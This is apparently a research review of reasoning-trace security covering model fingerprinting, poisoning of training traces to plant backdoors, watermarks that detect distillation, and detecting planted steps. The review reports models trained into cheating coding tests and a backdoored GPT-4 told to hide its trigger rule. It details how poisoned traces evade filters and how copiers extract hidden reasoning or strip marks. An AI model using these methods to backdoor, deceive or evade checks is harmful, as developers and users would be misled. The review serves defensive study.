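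CoTSRF works on models that are already public, doesn't affect their performance and needs only text from the suspect model. Its questions also look ordinary, so a filter that blocks strange text wouldn't stop them. The same filter would stop the prompts of TRAP, an older fingerprinting method that uses meaningless strings.

### From a match to an accusation

| Method | How the owner tests a suspect | False alarms | After fine-tuning | After compression |
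|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTGuard | Compares outside traces with known styles | Unclear, possibly 51–64% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| R-CoT | Sends a trigger and looks for extra checks | 0% without the trigger; unrelated models untested | At least 95.7% | Untested |
| BiCoT | Asks ordinary questions and reads token probabilities | Threshold set for 0.1% | 99.55–100%, after at most about 80 examples | 94.55% |
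| CoTSRF | Compares reasoning on 50 or 100 questions | 0–3% on two new models; up to 85.5% at extreme settings | 100% on one model | Untested |

BiCoT has the best evidence of the four if the suspect service reveals token probabilities. If the service returns only text, CoTSRF is more credible, at least until someone runs R-CoT's test on unrelated models.

None of the four papers includes the sealed commitment that Adi and colleagues considered necessary, so an accused company could argue that the owner chose the key after seeing the company's model. This objection applies especially to BiCoT, whose key is just a direction. Someone with a copy of an unmarked model's weights might be able to search for a direction that its digits already align with, then claim the model as their own. Lu and colleagues found that random keys fail the test, but they didn't try keys that someone had searched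 for. The owner could answer most of this objection with little effort by publishing a commitment to the key before releasing the model. The owner of a fingerprinted model could similarly commit to the questions, the extractor and the threshold before testing any suspect models.

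## Poisoning only the reasoning in training data, 2025 and 2026

Most attackers who train a backdoor into a model leave evidence in the training data. ShadowCoT's poisoned examples, for instance, contain a trigger in the question, faulty reasoning and a wrong answer, so checking the answers could expose them. In September 2025, researchers asked whether an attacker could change a model's behaviour by altering only the reasoning traces, leaving every question and answer correct.

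This matters because many developers train on traces that strangers have published. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, list one collection, OpenThoughts-114k, with about 76,000 downloads a month. A developer can check a maths answer automatically, but a trace may run to thousands of tokens, and honest traces contain false starts and detours too. An attacker could upload an altered copy of a good dataset and wait for someone to use it. (Model providers can also rewrite their own traces before release, in order to detect copying.)

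### A false claim split across many examples

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tried to make a model solve the wrong problem. Their main test used four similar maths problems. The answer to each is the last three digits of a product, either a factorial or the first few numbers of the Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne sequence multiplied together.

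A poisoned example begins with genuine reasoning about one of these problems. The trace then presents the problem as equivalent to the next one on the list and solves that one instead. The final answer is still correct for the original problem. For 5!, the trace might multiply the first five Fibonacci numbers and get 30, while the answer section gives 120.

The researchers call this "decomposed" poison because no single example contains the whole detour. Some examples lead from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, others from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and others from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. The attacker hopes that the trained model will combine these steps. The trigger is the problem itself, however the user words it, so there is no odd word or phrase for a filter to detect.

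Foerster and colleagues added 30 to 210 poisoned examples to s1K, a public set of 1,000 reasoning traces, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. They then tested the model on 400 questions containing numbers that weren't in the poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Traces that ended on another problem | Answers about another problem | Correct answers |
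|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% | 66% |
| 150 | 13.0% | 58% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% | 68% |

The poison clearly changed the traces. A quarter of the questions were about the last problem in the chain, which doesn't link to another problem. Without those questions, the highest rate of diverted traces would be 85%. But few of the diverted traces changed the final answer. As the number of poisoned examples rose from 60 to 210, the share of diverted traces rose sixfold, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

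The correct answers are weaker evidence than they look, because many factorials and Fibonacci products both end in 000, so a model that solved the wrong problem could still give the right answer. The count of diverted answers may also be too low, because it includes only answers that are recognisably about another problem. In some cases, the researchers saw the model return to the original problem in its answer but reuse a number from the diverted trace without saying so.

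Splitting the poison worked poorly. In the main test, the model followed two links in a row on at most 9% of the questions about any one problem, and three in a row on at most 3%. On two sets of coding problems, the largest amount of poison diverted 36% to 41% of traces and 8% to 9% of answers, a smaller effect than on maths.

### Why the answers mostly stayed right

Foerster and colleagues give two explanations. One is that reasoning models detect the false link and correct themselves. This did happen, but the model explicitly discussed the discrepancy in only 17 of 680 traces. In one of those, it suggested that the question might have been mistranslated from Chinese, but still solved the wrong problem.

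Their other explanation, a disconnect between the trace and the answer, has better support. Special markers separate the trace from the answer, and the model seemed to treat the second marker as a signal to return to the original question. In one response printed in the paper, the trace moves from the factorial to Lucas numbers, but the answer section works through the factorial again from scratch, unaffected by the poisoning.

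The model may have learned to disregard diverted traces because every poisoned training example shows one followed by a correct answer. One variant of the experiment supports this reading. When the researchers put wrong answers in the examples for the last link, the attack affected 84% of the answers for that link. The rate stayed at about 14% for the other two links, whose examples still had correct answers.

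They also tried putting the same nonsense string at the start of the diverted reasoning and at the start of the answer. With 210 poisoned examples, this raised the share of diverted answers from 14% to 19.25%.

### Thought-Transfer

The *Thought-Transfer* attack appeared in January 2026, and four of its researchers had also worked on the earlier attack. *Thought-Transfer* reports a success rate of 5% to 15% for the earlier attack, roughly the range that the earlier paper gave for answers. The new attack also leaves questions and answers correct, but it aims to change the model's behaviour on a different task from the one in the poisoned examples.

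The attacker first picks some ordinary training examples as carriers, such as organic chemistry problems. A reasoning model then writes traces about the target topic, such as online privacy, that include the behaviour the attacker wants. Finally, the attacker blends each of these into a carrier's trace, leaving the carrier's correct answer in place. The attacker can simply join the two traces with a linking sentence or, more subtly, have another model combine them, perhaps by comparing the care a chemist takes with reagents to the care people should take with their data.

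Chaudhari and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on s1K after altering 10 of its 1,000 traces, or 1%. For the coding test, they altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, also 1%. They measured success on 100 new questions about the target topic, and the table shows the results for the woven version.

| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Carrier examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
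| Recommend a fictional chemistry textbook | Organic chemistry | 79% |
| Treat aromaticity, a chemical property, as exclusive to benzene-like molecules | Organic chemistry | 43% |
| Recommend a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic | Organic chemistry | 69% |
| Exaggerate the anonymity that VPNs provide | Organic chemistry | 22% |
| Use an unverified lookalike of a popular code library | Various programming tasks | 98% |

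The original model did none of these things in the tests with a reported baseline. In the two chemistry tests, the trained model never showed the behaviour on unrelated topics, so the target topic acted as a trigger.

The phrase "unrelated tasks" somewhat overstates the transfer from chemistry to privacy. The training data contained no questions about online privacy, but the altered traces discussed it and named the VPN. The model had to carry information from the traces over into its answers, rather than infer a preference for that VPN from chemistry. That is still a notable result from ten examples.

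### Better scores and a lasting effect

Training on the poisoned dataset also improved the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500, from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA (a test of graduate-level science) and from 20.0% to 33.3% on the AIME. These gains are relative to the model before any training on traces, and they probably come from the unaltered 99% of the data. Chaudhari and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed about the same as they varied the amount of poison. The attack therefore neither improves nor spoils a dataset, and a developer who saw the scores would have good reason to keep the model.

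Further training did little to remove the behaviour. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of clean data lowered the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 80%. On a 3-billion-parameter model, preference training, which teaches a model to favour good solutions over bad ones, lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell further, from 63.8% to 51.2%.

### Filtering the traces

Both teams tried to find the poisoned traces before training. Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to flag examples with inconsistent reasoning. It flagged 63.8% of one poisoned set, but also 43.9% of the clean examples, because clean traces digress too.

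Chaudhari and colleagues first tried to filter out poisoned traces using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than deleting traces at random. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score each trace for consistency. This flagged 41% of the traces that the attacker had simply joined together, 18% of the woven ones and 14% of the clean ones. At those rates, filtering a set of 990 clean traces and ten woven ones would remove about 139 clean traces and two woven ones.

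These tests don't rule out a better filter. The poisoned traces were all about organic chemistry and the clean ones about other subjects, so the scores may partly reflect the subject. A defender can also look for patterns across the whole dataset. Foerster and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 group the kinds of inconsistency found in 210 poisoned and 210 clean examples. Some groups matched the poisoned problems, but the researchers concluded that a defender who didn't already know what the poison looked like would struggle to tell them from innocent mistakes. This approach might work better against a product name that recurs in chemistry problems than against a false idea, which an attacker can put in many different words.

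### Why only one attack reached the answers

| | Decomposed poison | Thought-Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
| Poison share | 5.7–17.4% | 1% |
| Change to the trace | Switches to a different problem | Adds reasoning about another topic |
| Target questions in the training data | Yes, with correct answers | No |
| Desired result | An answer to the wrong problem | A recommendation, false idea or unsafe line of code |
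| Success in the answer | 3.25–14% | 22–98% |

The most likely reason for the difference is in the fourth row. Foerster and colleagues wanted wrong answers to the same problems for which their training data supplied right ones, so the traces conflicted with the answers. In Thought-Transfer, no answer in the training data contradicts the attacker's goal. The chemistry answers don't mention a VPN, but chemistry answers normally wouldn't. The amount of poison can't explain the difference, since the weaker attack used far more.

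The attacks also tried to make models say different things. A model can recommend a textbook without contradicting its training, but calling a factorial a product of Fibonacci numbers contradicts basic maths. Within *Thought-Transfer* alone, recommendations succeeded 69% to 79% of the time and false ideas 22% to 43%. Even the false ideas did better than the decomposed poison, so the difference in targets can't be the whole explanation.

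Even single detours rarely reached the answer, so the need to join several links matters less. The two teams also used different models and training methods, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would be to remove the correct answers to the target problems from Foerster and colleagues' data and see whether the detours then reached the answers.

### What the two results imply about faithfulness

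In the decomposed attack, many traces were unfaithful because they described work on one problem while the model answered another. An auditor could correctly flag these traces as tampered with, but would be mistaken to conclude that the answers were bad. In other cases, the trace contained a correct solution but the model gave a wrong answer.

Thought-Transfer tests how traces affect a model when they are used as training data. Only the traces differed from the clean data, so they must have caused the new behaviour. That doesn't establish that the trace the model writes when it later answers a question causes the recommendation. Testing this would require deleting the product from that trace and checking whether it disappeared from the answer, and the researchers don't report doing so. When they varied how long the model could think, the rate of textbook recommendations stayed at around 80%,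 so the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on long reasoning. The two papers are compatible, because a model can learn a habit from traces in training and still make little use of the trace it has just written.

Other experiments suggest that the content of a trace matters more on hard problems. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic maths problems, each paired with its correct answer and a trace from a different problem. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. They succeeded mostly on short problems. On problems with 15 operations, their accuracy was 20%, compared with 99% for a model trained on proper traces, and on longer problems it was close to the score from always answering zero. Foerster and colleagues' model could often solve its problems again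 in the answer section, so their result may not hold for problems that need the whole trace.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, inserted realistic mistakes into grade-school maths data and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on it. The damage was smallest when only the traces were wrong and largest when only the answers were wrong, which again suggests that answers have more influence than traces. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then restored accuracy to about 60%, the level reached from clean data. This should reassure developers worried about careless mistakes in traces. The same training offers less protection from Thought-Transfer, because rewarding correct maths answers does not penalise a model for recommending a VPN.

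Training on reasoning traces can also cause bad behavior unintentionally. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, describes models trained only on honest solutions to coding problems. The model that wrote the solutions had been told to cheat the tests, and the researchers kept only the solutions that didn't. About half of the traces still mentioned the tests. Training on this data made GPT-4o cheat more often. Two GPT-4.1 models, which already cheated a lot, cheated less after this training, but still more than after ordinary training. The traces are the likely cause, but this isn't proven. The researchers agreed with a commenter that training on the answers alone would be a valuable further test.

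### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Poisoning 1% of a very large dataset takes a lot of text, but a backdoor's success may depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more data for the larger ones, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

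The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

The figure of 250 comes from training models to produce gibberish, which is easy to learn, so it is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues caution that more complex behaviours might need more data. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters and didn't check whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

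None of these experiments involved reasoning traces, and the studies that did don't show whether the attack depends on the number of altered traces or their share of the training data. Foerster and colleagues kept the clean data at 1,000 examples, so the number and the share rose together. Chaudhari and colleagues' main tests used 10 altered examples in 1,000 and 200 in 20,000, both 1%. If ten altered traces were also enough in a collection of 100,000, the attack would be much easier to carry out and the traces much harder to find.

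Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a certain first name. Training a second copy of the model on these lists alone had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for prompts without the name, the trained model replied in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the others. They suggest that the model needs the ordinary lists as a contrast to learn that the name matters.

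That experiment used lists of numbers as the poison, so it is unknown whether reasoning traces behave the same way. If they do, a developer couldn't show that a suspicious batch of traces was safe by training a model on that batch alone. The test would also have to include the clean data the developer planned to mix in.

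## Marks in reasoning traces that reveal copying, 2026

Thought-Transfer worked because a model picks up habits from altered reasoning traces even when every answer is correct. In 2026, several groups used this effect defensively, marking a teacher model's traces so that a student trained on them would carry the mark too. R-CoT had marked the owner's model and CoTGuard had marked the text its agents exchange, but neither was designed to show that a different model had learned from marked traces.

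### Why copiers want the traces

A copier usually distils a model by saving its replies to many questions and fine-tuning a student model to reproduce them token by token. A bare answer such as 54 gives the student little to imitate, but a reasoning trace also shows how to reach that answer.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used GSM8K to compare training on full reasoning traces with training on answers alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 74.9% of the problems after training with the traces and 6.1% without them. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, the figures were 57.7% and 5.2%. Part of the gap probably arises because a student that sees only answers learns to skip its working.

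Companies therefore hide their models' full traces, and copiers try to extract them. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation the company first observed in early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to expose the hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

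OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a response that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in the company's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries.

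Hiding reasoning traces doesn't end copying. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which copiers expanded answers and short summaries into synthetic traces and recovered much of the benefit of the real ones.

Copying is also hard to prove to outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from early 2026, attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. The company relied on internet addresses, request data and similar clues, most of which only Anthropic can see. A mark that passes into the student model would let a judge check the suspect model itself for evidence of copying.

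### Whether any laboratory marks its traces

No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it marks its reasoning traces to detect copying. The closest case is Anthropic, which watermarks the text that Claude writes. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) says Anthropic does this to comply with European transparency rules. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) describes the method as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text that subtly influences the model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark also covers models released before the rules took effect in August 2026, although some of these may not carry it reliably under unusual settings.

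Marks of this kind can pass to a student model, so Anthropic might be able to use its watermark to detect copying. It is unclear whether the watermark also covers Claude's hidden reasoning. The other laboratories have not said whether they mark their traces, which is weak evidence either way, because a company that did so would have good reason not to warn copiers.

### Trace rewriting

Ma and colleagues released their method in February 2026. It plants a small secret fact in the student:

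1. The owner chooses a trigger and a target. Both can be arbitrary, such as a meaningless code and a number.
2. The copier sends a question, and the teacher writes its trace as usual.
3. In some cases, a second model rewrites the trace before the copier receives it. The rewritten version keeps the logical steps and the answer but also states, somewhere inconspicuous, that the trigger equals the target.
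4. The copier trains a student on the collected traces.
5. The owner gives the trigger to a suspect model and checks whether it responds with the target.

For the stall that sells 27 apples at £2 each, the rewritten trace would still reach £54 but would also contain an equation unrelated to the apples. The student has learned a harmless backdoor. The owner controls only the traces, not the questions, the choice of student or the training.

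The method has to meet four conditions. T is the teacher, T′ is the teacher with rewriting, S is a student trained on the original traces and S′ is a student trained on the rewritten traces. V(M) = 1 means the test finds the mark in model M, Acc is accuracy and ε is a small number.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The test finds the mark in nearly every student trained on rewritten traces | Pr[V(S′) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε |
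| Few false alarms | The test almost never finds the mark in a student trained on unmarked traces | Pr[V(S) = 1] ≤ ε |
| Student accuracy | The mark costs the student almost no accuracy | Acc(S) − Acc(S′) ≤ ε |
| Teacher accuracy | Rewriting costs the teacher almost no accuracy | Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε |

The third condition is needed because a student model that performed badly would give the copier a reason to inspect the traces.

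### How many queries the test needs

The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model did the rewriting. One in ten traces carried the mark. For each number of queries, Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly chosen prompts.

| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 queries | False alarms with 20 queries |
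|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For the largest student model, a single query was nearly always enough to detect copying. An older method that marks text by swapping synonyms also detected most copies, but with five queries it flagged models that were not copies in 76% to 80% of trials.

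Ma and colleagues describe their false alarm rate as essentially zero. That is plausible when the mark pairs a meaningless code with an arbitrary number, because an unrelated model is unlikely to produce that number in response to the code. But the trials are limited evidence for it. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the trials varied the prompts but not the innocent models. If 10% of suspect models were copies and the false alarm rate were 2%, about 85% of flags would be correct.

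The researchers also tried pairs with a meaning. One gave the student a false account of which model had taught it, and another made it say it had learned from marked text. Five queries were enough in every case except the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the admission. An admission seems a poor mark anyway, since a model that hadn't learned from marked text could also answer yes.

The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0% with the marks in place, probably because the rewriting model, which was much larger, corrected some of its mistakes. Ma and colleagues give this explanation for similar gains in their other experiments, and those gains disappeared when the rewriter was no larger than the teacher. A laboratory that marks its best model therefore shouldn't expect an improvement, and it would have to pay for the rewriting.

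### Whether a copier could remove the planted fact

Ma and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning the traces: deleting the text around every equals sign, paraphrasing everything, and applying a technique designed to remove statistical watermarks. The mark remained detectable each time, and paraphrasing strengthened it. All three methods also lowered the student's accuracy. The researchers conclude that any cleaning strong enough to hide the mark would also ruin the reasoning the copier wanted.

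That conclusion is too broad, because their paraphraser was a simple tool that damaged the structure of the traces. When Chang and colleagues had a modern language model paraphrase traces that carried a different kind of mark, the students' accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68–69% to over 77%. A capable model told to remove anything irrelevant to the solution might delete the planted equation and leave the reasoning intact, but nobody has reported trying this.

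A copier could also search for repetition. About 520 of the roughly 5,200 traces in the training set would have included the same odd pair. Ma and colleagues assume that the copier doesn't know the pair, but a program that lists rare strings appearing in hundreds of unrelated solutions might find it. An owner could make this harder by giving each customer a different pair, which would also help identify the account that collected the traces. The experiments didn't test this.

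### Making the traces harder to learn from

Trace rewriting can also make traces less useful for training a student model, a separate aim from identifying copies. The rewriting model turns the traces into dense technical prose that still reaches the right answer. This reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3 percentage points, from 74.9% to 13.6% for the small Qwen model on GSM8K.

The two aims conflict, because a mark should not change the student's accuracy and this treatment is meant to destroy it. The rewriting also affects honest customers who read the traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the rewritten traces an average readability score of 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 for the originals. The loss is small, but the scores came from a model, and people might find the dense prose more tiring.

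### Marks in the choice of words

Other marks are in the choice of tokens rather than in a planted fact. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token, and a secret key can influence which one it picks. A student model trained on enough of this text develops a slight preference for the same choices.

In one common scheme, the teacher uses the key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a new green list and red list at every step. It makes all green tokens slightly more likely, so its text contains more of them than chance would produce.

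Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, aim the boost at the tokens that a student is most likely to learn from. (Despite its name, the method plants a watermark.) The owner doesn't know which student a copier will use, so a small stand-in model supplies the estimate. For each token t, the boost is proportional to

q · (g − L)

Here q is the probability the stand-in assigns to the token, g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability of all green tokens at that step. Likely green tokens get a large upward push, unlikely green tokens get almost none, and likely red tokens get a downward push.

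### A worked test for copying

To test a suspect, the owner gives it the beginnings of many texts, lets it add one token to each, and counts how many of those tokens are green. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's choices have nothing to do with the key. If green lists cover half the vocabulary, about half the tokens should then be green. Xu and colleagues prove that if a share s of n tokens is green, and s is above one half, a cautious p-value is

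p = exp(−2n(s − 0.5)²)

The p-value is an upper limit on how often an unrelated model would reach a share that high by chance. If 52% of the tokens are green, p is about 0.45 for 1,000 tokens, which isn't evidence of copying, but about 0.0003 (1 in 3,000) for 10,000 tokens.

The probability that the suspect is a copy also depends on the share of copies among suspects, so a p-value of 0.0003 doesn't mean a 99.97% chance that it is one. The p-value calculation requires the texts to all end in different pairs of tokens, because the last two tokens determine the green list. The owner must also have fixed the key before looking at the suspect, and could prove this with a sealed commitment like the one Adi and colleagues proposed.

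In the most realistic experiment, the student had a different design from the stand-in, and the owner could see only the student's text. The test detected 55% of marked students and flagged none of the 100 unmarked ones. The ordinary green-list method detected 24% of marked students.

The mark lowered the teacher's accuracy. At that strength, the teacher solved 67% of the GSM8K problems, whereas Ma and colleagues measured about 89% for the same teacher without a mark, under somewhat different settings. A company would be unlikely to accept such a loss for all its customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the responses to requests that look like attempts to copy the model. This would spare most users the loss in accuracy but leave the copier with a mixture of marked and unmarked traces.

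### TextSeal: a mark that leaves the odds unchanged

In May 2026, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, from Meta, described a mark that favours no token on average. An ordinary model draws its next token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. TextSeal replaces the random draw with secret numbers. The key and the last three tokens give every candidate a number R between 0 and 1, and the model picks the candidate with the highest value of

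R^(1/p)

where p is the candidate's normal probability. Suppose "So" has the secret number 0.3 and "Thus" has 0.8. If each word has a probability of 0.5, the values are 0.09 and 0.64, and the model writes "Thus". If "So" has a probability of 0.9 and "Thus" 0.1, the values are about 0.26 and 0.11, and it writes "So". Over many draws, each word still appears as often as its probability says it should.

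TextSeal switches at random between two keys, because with only one, the same prompt would always produce the same text. In 6,000 comparisons, human judges preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times, and rated the rest as ties. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks barely changed, though coding scores fell by about two points.

Sander and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher into a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, using 2,352 marked traces. The test for copying gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, and the student did at least as well on GSM8K as one trained on unmarked traces.

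The test requires unusual access, however strong that number looks. The owner has to feed the student model the exact traces it trained on and read its top prediction at every position. The owner may have kept copies of those traces, but would have to know which customer's records to use. The suspect model's weights would also have to be public or available to a judge, so the test is mostly impractical for a rival's closed service.

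### Watermark Basins: reading the mark from text alone

Chang and colleagues, also at Meta, developed a test in October 2026 that needs only the suspect's ordinary replies. The name comes from their finding that marked traces move a student's parameters in a direction specific to the key, as well as in the direction that any student takes when it learns the task. The test looks for that first direction indirectly:

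1. The owner collects the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions on a subject it may have copied, such as maths.
2. The teacher answers 512 other questions under the real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
3. For each set of answers, the owner calculates how a small separate model would have to change to make that text more likely. This gives one direction per set.
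4. The owner removes the parts of these directions that unmarked models have in common, then measures how closely the suspect's direction matches each key's.

Under the null hypothesis, the suspect's text carries no information about the real key, so the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. If d decoys match the suspect's text at least as well as the real key does, the p-value is (1 + d) / 1,000, which is always at least 0.001.

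The researchers used TextSeal as the mark and tested 1,200 student models of 24 designs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the mark depended on one previous token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method that uses only text detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

Chang and colleagues say that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a copier can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. Their results mostly support this, but one student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model, solved 87% of GSM8K problems, and the three-token test caught it only 24% of the time.

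The owner also has to guess what the copier used the traces for. In one experiment, the students had trained on a single collection of maths problems. With the one-token mark and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the test detected 96% of them when it used new questions from that collection, 56% with questions from the MATH set and 3% with GSM8K. It detected none with coding questions or general chat, so a negative result doesn't clear a suspect.

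### Mixed data and paraphrasing

A copier may combine traces from several sources. With the three-token mark, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training traces were marked. It detected more than 90% of students, at a false alarm rate of 1%, once 75% of the traces were marked. Xu and colleagues also found that their mark weakened as the share of marked traces fell.

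Trace rewriting seems far better in this respect because it marks only 10% of traces, but Ma and colleagues studied only copiers who take all their traces from one teacher. If that teacher supplied only a tenth of a copier's data, 1% of the total would contain the planted fact. The mark might still survive, since the Thought-Transfer attack succeeded with 1% of traces altered.

Marks in word choice are seriously vulnerable to paraphrasing. Chang and colleagues' test still caught 90% to 100% of student models at a 5% false alarm rate after mild rewording, but at most 33% after moderate rewording. The students were also more accurate after the rewording, so the only drawback for the copier would be the extra computing. A planted fact should be sturdier, because it can survive rewording as long as the trigger and target remain.

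### Further training and reinforcement learning

A copier can also keep training the student after distillation. Chang and colleagues trained marked students on another 1,900 clean traces about code and science. Detection from text fell to about chance, and GSM8K accuracy rose by one to five points. They argue that the mark is still in the weights, because a test with direct access to the model and its original training traces still found it. In their appendix, however, they attribute that result to the student's memory of those particular traces, and the same test lost 41 to 87 points on new questions.

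Reinforcement learning interfered with detection much less. Students trained this way on maths, logic puzzles or following instructions were still detected every time at a false alarm rate of 5%. However, the runs were short, used groups of 10 to 20 students, and changed the parameters at most a tenth as much as the other training did. A company building a serious reasoning model would probably use far more reinforcement learning, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

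The title of a September 2026 paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, seems to suggest the opposite. Even if its claim is right for defences that degrade the student, it would not automatically apply to marks. Rewarding correct answers directly helps a damaged student regain accuracy, but it doesn't penalise a harmless mark or Thought-Transfer's recommendations. The planted fact still needs to be tested after reinforcement learning, since Ma and colleagues examined only students fresh from ordinary fine-tuning.

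### Which mark suits which suspect

| | Trace rewriting | Antidistillation Fingerprinting | TextSeal, with direct access | Watermark Basins, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The fact is visible to anyone who finds it | Hidden in word choice, but strong marks spoil the text | Hidden in word choice | Same mark as TextSeal in the main tests |
| Access to the suspect | 5 to 20 queries | The suspect must continue partly written texts | The model itself and its training traces | Replies to about 1,900 questions |
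| False alarms | 0–2% in 100 trials | None in 100 trials | Controlled by the p-value | Controlled by the p-value, down to 0.1% |
| After paraphrasing | Survived a simple paraphraser | Untested | 53–55% detected after moderate rewording | At most 33% detected after moderate rewording |
| With mixed data | Untested with other sources | Weakens | Not reported | Fails at 10% marked, strong at 75% |
| After further training | Untested | Untested | Mostly survives on the original traces | Survives short reinforcement learning, but other training can hide it |

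The paraphrasing and further-training results for TextSeal come from Chang and colleagues. The paraphrasing figures in the last two columns are for a false alarm rate of 5%.

For a closed commercial service, trace rewriting is the most practical of the four, because the owner needs only a few ordinary queries. Its biggest risk is that the copier finds the planted fact first. A statistical mark is much harder to spot, and its false alarm rate has a firmer mathematical basis, but a copier can weaken it without knowing it exists, by rewording the traces or training on other data. An owner could use both, since TextSeal leaves the teacher's accuracy almost unchanged and a few planted facts would cover some of the cases where the statistical signal fades.

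*Asking Back* (May 2026) places the mark in how the model interacts rather than in its wording. An owner could presumably test for it by conversing with the suspect model, but a student model trained only on reasoning traces might never learn it.

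## Checking the written reasoning for steps that do not belong

Ownership marks help a company recognise its own model, but people who use a model worry about whether an attacker planted a step in its reasoning trace. Researchers have tried to catch such steps since 2024, first by questioning the suspect model and later by giving its trace to a separate auditor.

### Chain-of-Scrutiny: comparing the reasoning with the answer

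Many backdoors link a trigger directly to an answer and bypass the reasoning. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, proposed that a model which has to work through the question properly will then tend to contradict itself. Their method needs only ordinary access to the model:

1. The user adds a worked example to the prompt. It shows the model how to restate the question, assess each option and only then choose.
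2. A checker compares the new response with the model's original answer. It raises an alarm if the answer has changed, if the reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer.

GPT-4 checked the reasoning in the experiments, but a user could also check it by reading. In one case, the backdoored model answered a physics question about what a person could estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. It wrote that comparing the two can help to estimate the object's distance, which was option D, and then chose option C.

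The main attack gave the model hidden instructions to choose C whenever the trigger appeared and to conceal this rule. It worked every time on GPT-4. The table shows how often Chain-of-Scrutiny detected the attack and how often it falsely flagged ordinary questions put to an untampered model.

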